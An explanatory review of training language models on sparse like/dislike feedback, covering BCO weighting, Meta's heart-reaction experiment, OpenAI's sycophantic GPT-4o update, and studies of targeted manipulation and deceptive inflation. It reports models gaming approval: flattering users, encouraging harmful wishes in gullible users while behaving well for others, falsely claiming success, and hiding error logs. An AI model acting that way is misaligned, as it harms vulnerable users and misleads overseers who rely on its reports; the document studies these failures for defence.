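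The estimate depends heavily on the assumed propensities. It is 58% if the developer assumes displeased users click three times as often as pleased ones, and 82% if the developer assumes ten times. Even with the right weights, 22 labels give a standard error of roughly 10 points. To learn the propensities, the developer needs opinions from people who didn't click. The developer could, for instance, ask a random sample of users, although some of them won't answer either.

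Weights that correctly estimate approval aren't necessarily the best weights for training. Weights of 100 and 20 give a negative weight ratio of 0.2. Losing outputs then have 0.43 times the total weight of winning ones, below KTO's recommended range of 0.67 to 1.

A single weight for all likes also can't correct the bias that arises when users like some kinds of pleasing replies more often than others. Suppose 140 of the 700 pleasing replies are flattering and the other 560 are useful, and users like 3% of the flattering ones and 0.5% of the useful ones. The total is the same 7 likes, but flattering replies get 60% of them despite being only 20% of the pleasing replies. Multiplying every like by 100 doesn't change that 60% share, and neither does BCO's use of equal totals for wins and losses.

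### BCO's correction for different prompts

Liked and disliked replies often come from different kinds of prompt. Jung and colleagues give the example of a model that writes well but codes badly, so most likes come from writing prompts and most dislikes from coding prompts. A model trained on these labels may partly learn to distinguish writing prompts from coding prompts instead of good answers from bad ones.

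BCO therefore weights each losing output by how much more common its prompt is among the likes than among the dislikes:

$$w(x) = \frac{p^+(x)}{p^-(x)}$$

Suppose there are 100 likes, 80 for writing and 20 for coding, and 100 dislikes, 20 for writing and 80 for coding. Each disliked piece of writing gets a weight of 4 and each disliked program a weight of 0.25, so the weighted dislikes have the same mix of writing and coding as the likes. Real prompts don't fall into two types, so Jung and colleagues train a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the label is a like, and use the predicted odds of a like as the weight.

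In one test, most winning answers came from one collection of tasks and most losing answers from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both a winning and a losing answer, KTO and uncorrected BCO made the model worse on one of the two collections, while corrected BCO improved it on both.

The quality of the classifier mattered. In the StableLM experiment, the correction raised the win rate to 16.2% with the average of eight classifiers, but only to 14.6% with one. The exact ratio may matter less, since weighting dislikes most on prompts where a like and a dislike were about equally probable also beat both KTO and uncorrected BCO. Both weighting schemes reduce the influence of dislikes on prompts that rarely get likes, which may explain much of the benefit.

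This reduction is a drawback in the example, because the model does worst at coding and the correction cuts the weight on its coding failures to a quarter. Prompts that get only dislikes would have almost no influence. Jung and colleagues also tried the reverse, weighting the likes so that their prompts match those of the dislikes. This gave the best results on one of three datasets but did worse than no correction on another.

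The formula for the weights assumes equal numbers of likes and dislikes. With ten dislikes per like, a classifier fitted to the raw data would give every dislike a tenth of the intended weight, unless the developer rebalanced the data first.

More fundamentally, the correction assumes that the two sets of labels differ only in their prompts. It cannot account for displeased users clicking more often, or for users liking flattering answers more readily than useful answers to the same question. The experiments don't test this assumption, because Jung and colleagues derived a label for every answer from its helpfulness score, so no labels were missing.

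### Meta's "love" reaction

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained a chatbot on a much rarer signal. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply and choose a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. Han and colleagues chose this reaction partly because it predicted who would keep using the product. A 10-percentage-point rise in a user's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

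They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, using a million replies, of which 100,000 had one. All other replies counted as 0, whether the user disliked them or just moved on. Even so, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the real rate of hearts. But none of those versions had been optimised for hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that the score stays accurate once a model is trained to maximise it.

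The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using reward models for helpfulness, safety and hearts. In every version, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. For each prompt, the model produced four answers and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty. In a live test, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

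| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase at the higher weight is clear. The 9.7% increase at the lower weight is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The true interval is probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent although the same user can send many.

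The version with the higher weight also learned to end conversations for no reason. When a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and did so again after each further message. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart, since users often leave one at the end of a pleasant chat. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

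The goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. If replies containing "bye" still receive hearts at twice the usual rate, adding the word to another 2.1% of all replies would raise the total by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from a broader change in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

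It's unclear how much of the increase reflects better replies. A reward model that counts silence as 0 predicts the chance that a reply pleases the user multiplied by the chance that a pleased user reacts, and training can raise either. In the earlier example, if the model doubled its flattering replies from 140 to 280 but still pleased 700 users in total, likes would rise by 50%, from 7 to 10.5.

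Han and colleagues tried several safeguards. The reward model sometimes penalised proper refusals, because users rarely give a refusal a heart. Filtering such examples out of its training data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward, but the safety score still fell somewhat in both versions. They kept the reward model's bias towards long answers small, and answer length changed by no more than 2%. The weight was the most effective control. At 0.1, "bye" became more common, but the model didn't repeat it turn after turn. They suggest, but did not test, rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high.

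### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem on a larger scale, in a chatbot with 500 million weekly users. The update included the click-based reward signal mentioned earlier, changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI reports that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement).

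The company released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th it had seen that the model was behaving badly and had added instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

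The way OpenAI's tests failed before the release matters to anyone who trains on clicks. The company compares candidate models in small live tests, partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates. Users in those tests seemed to like the update, but this was weak evidence that it was better, because a model trained to get approval should do well on a test of approval. The automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well.

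OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative. It also plans to let volunteers try some models early.

This episode is weaker evidence about binary labels than Meta's experiment, whose three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. OpenAI did not publish the weight on the clicks or a comparison with the same update without them, and it says only that the clicks likely played a role.

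### Simulated users who reward harm

Neither company reported whether its model treated some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users because an experiment could have harmed real people. They repeatedly collected conversations with the current model, labelled especially good and bad ones using the simulated users' feedback, and trained the model on those labels with KTO. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and other language models played the users.

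| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking help | A booking that seems to have worked | To claim success after an error |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience soon after taking it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

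The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. This alone isn't very surprising, since the simulated users rewarded it, though the model almost never behaved that way at first and KTO could reinforce the behaviour only after random sampling produced it.

More importantly, Williams and colleagues tested a mix of users in the therapy setting. Some were "gameable", meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving the other users appropriate answers. The descriptions often hinted that the gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the effect persisted without such hints.

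A hypothetical example shows why a small minority of gameable users is enough. Suppose these users approve of 90% of harmful replies and 30% of sound ones, while other users approve of 10% of harmful replies and 80% of sound ones.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Harmful replies to everyone | 11.6% |
| Sound replies to everyone | 79.0% |
| Harmful replies to gameable users only | 80.2% |

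Targeting gets the most approval whenever the model can tell the groups apart. It also raises the average by only 1.2 points, which a developer could easily mistake for a small general improvement. Uneven labelling would give the minority more influence. If gameable users are 2% of users but click five times as often as others, they supply 9% of the labels.

One of the two kinds of safeguard Williams and colleagues tried was to mix in standard safety data, with each preference pair split into a win and a loss. Even when this made up 75% of the training data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. It did improve the model's results on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, which could falsely reassure a developer. These benchmarks were poor at detecting harmful models anyway. Many of the harmful models scored about the same as the original, and the model that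 targeted 2% of users showed no difference.

The other safeguard was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles or a five-point harm scale, and also tried using the removed replies as losing outputs. These filters often reduced the harm, but none was consistently best. In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught most of the harmful replies, but the model learned harmful behaviour from borderline cases that passed. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model then learned to talk users out of the booking, for example by casting doubt on the weather at their destination, which is harder for a filter or a user to identify as a problem.

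The simulation can't show how common gameable users are or how strongly they would reward harm, and Williams and colleagues concede that the advice setting is unrealistic. The experiment does show that average approval and general benchmarks can miss harm to a small group, so a developer needs to inspect conversations from the training distribution, particularly those flagged by a filter.

### When the person labelling cannot see everything

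In the booking example, a user who gives a thumbs-up to a false claim of success does so sincerely, but can't see that the booking failed. Neither more labels nor propensity weights would help, because the labels are wrong rather than missing.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse this problem mathematically. Let $s$ be everything that happened while the model worked, and $G(s)$ its true value to the person. The person sees only $O(s)$, such as a log file, and forms a belief $B$ about what might have happened. The value they expect is

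$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B\big(s'\,|\,O(s)\big)\,G(s')$$

If their preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with these expected values as rewards, a model trained on unlimited comparison data will learn to maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$, not $G$. Lang and colleagues show that DPO has the same problem. Their results cover comparisons, but a thumbs-up based on the same belief should contain the same error.

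One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages. We chose values of 6 for a successful installation, −4 for a visible failure, −5 for a hidden failure and 0 for no attempt, and assumed that half of all attempts succeed. Installing normally is then worth 1 on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth only 0.5. But a hidden failure leaves an empty log, and the person reading it may think that the agent never tried. If they think there is a 20% chance that an empty log means a hidden failure, they value it at −1 instead of −5, so hiding errors appears to be worth 2.5 on average. Hiding errors looks better than installing normally unless they put that chance at 80% or more.

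Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the model looks better than the alternative by making the person overestimate it more. In the opposite failure, overjustification, the model gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, a sceptical person may see an empty log after a successful installation and suspect that nothing happened. The model then learns to print long logs that the person would rather not read.

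They prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever partial observation leads training to a worse policy than the best one, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. The reason is fairly simple. Write $J$ for a policy's true average value, $J_{\text{obs}}$ for its apparent value, and $\bar E^+$ and $\bar E^-$ for the average amounts by which the person overestimates and underestimates it. Then

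$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$$

The learned policy has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best policy, so the left side is larger. The right side must therefore be larger too, which requires more overestimation (deceptive inflation), less underestimation (overjustification), or both.

The theory assumes that the person doesn't know how the model behaves. An ideal reasoner who knew the model's exact policy would expect hidden errors from a model that hides them, and the gap between $J_{\text{obs}}$ and $J$ would disappear. Real users could become more suspicious over time, but labels collected before then would still reward hiding errors.

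A possible remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the person could see and believe. Lang and colleagues tested this in four small simulations based on software installation. Standard training led to the wrong action in all four, and the corrected version led to the right one in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback did not determine which action was right.

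In the hidden-error example, a successful installation produces the same message whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the feedback can't show whether the person values the two differently. Even where the feedback does determine the person's values, the correction needs a model of their beliefs. Small mistakes in that model then cause only small errors, but nobody has such a model for ordinary users of a complex product. Lang and colleagues also suggest combining cheap labels from people with partial views with expensive ones from people who inspect everything, or letting people question the model about what it did.

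### Correcting demonstrations instead

Sometimes people can see the whole answer but can't judge it reliably. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) asked how best to use comparisons from such people when the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning also contain many mistakes. They mostly simulated the people with small language models, which wrote the demonstrations and judged a larger model's answers.

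Their method, iterative label refinement (ILR), uses the comparisons to edit the demonstrations. In each round:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune one model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the half it wasn't trained on, so that it can't just repeat memorised mistakes.
3. Ask the unreliable judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
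4. Replace up to 15% of the demonstrations, choosing the cases in which the judge preferred the new answer most confidently.
5. Fine-tune the original pretrained model on the edited set.

Even a weak judge can improve the demonstrations. Suppose the new answer is right and the demonstration wrong in 150 cases, and the reverse is true in another 150. A judge who is correct 60% of the time would replace 90 wrong demonstrations with right answers and 60 right demonstrations with wrong answers, a net gain of 30 correct demonstrations.

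The table gives accuracy on GSM8K for a 7-billion-parameter model with a 2-billion-parameter model as its supervisor.

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO with a loss for noisy labels | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| DPO on ILR-style comparisons | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| ILR | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

The difference was negligible after one round but reached nearly four points by the fourth. The third row shows a control that also compared the model's answers with the original demonstrations but used the results for DPO, and accuracy still declined. ILR's advantage therefore seems to come from how it uses the comparisons. ILR also did better than DPO in the other three simulated settings, which covered maths with a larger model, database queries and safe instruction-following.

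Ye and colleagues trace DPO's failure to the KL penalty. With perfect comparisons, a small $\beta$ worked best and DPO improved the model. With unreliable comparisons, a small $\beta$ let the model learn the judge's mistakes, while a large one kept it close to a reference model that had already learned mistakes from the demonstrations. ILR avoids this conflict by restarting from the pretrained model each round. It has no negative term, so it removes a rejected demonstration from the data instead of lowering its probability. ILR still needs the judge, because replacing demonstrations without comparisons lowered performance on every task.

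A smaller study with real people gave similar results. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations, and up to a minute for each comparison. Over two rounds, ILR improved the model steadily, while DPO improved it slowly or stopped improving it, depending on $\beta$. Ye and colleagues note that people under time pressure may make different mistakes from people facing a task beyond their ability. They compared ILR only with DPO and a few variants, so it's unknown whether ILR would beat KTO, BCO or on-policy reinforcement learning with the same labels.

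Like repeated pseudo-labelling, ILR does not remove systematic errors. For example, a person who sees only the log would replace an honest demonstration that reports an error with one that hides it, and the next model, trained to imitate that demonstration, would learn to hide errors.
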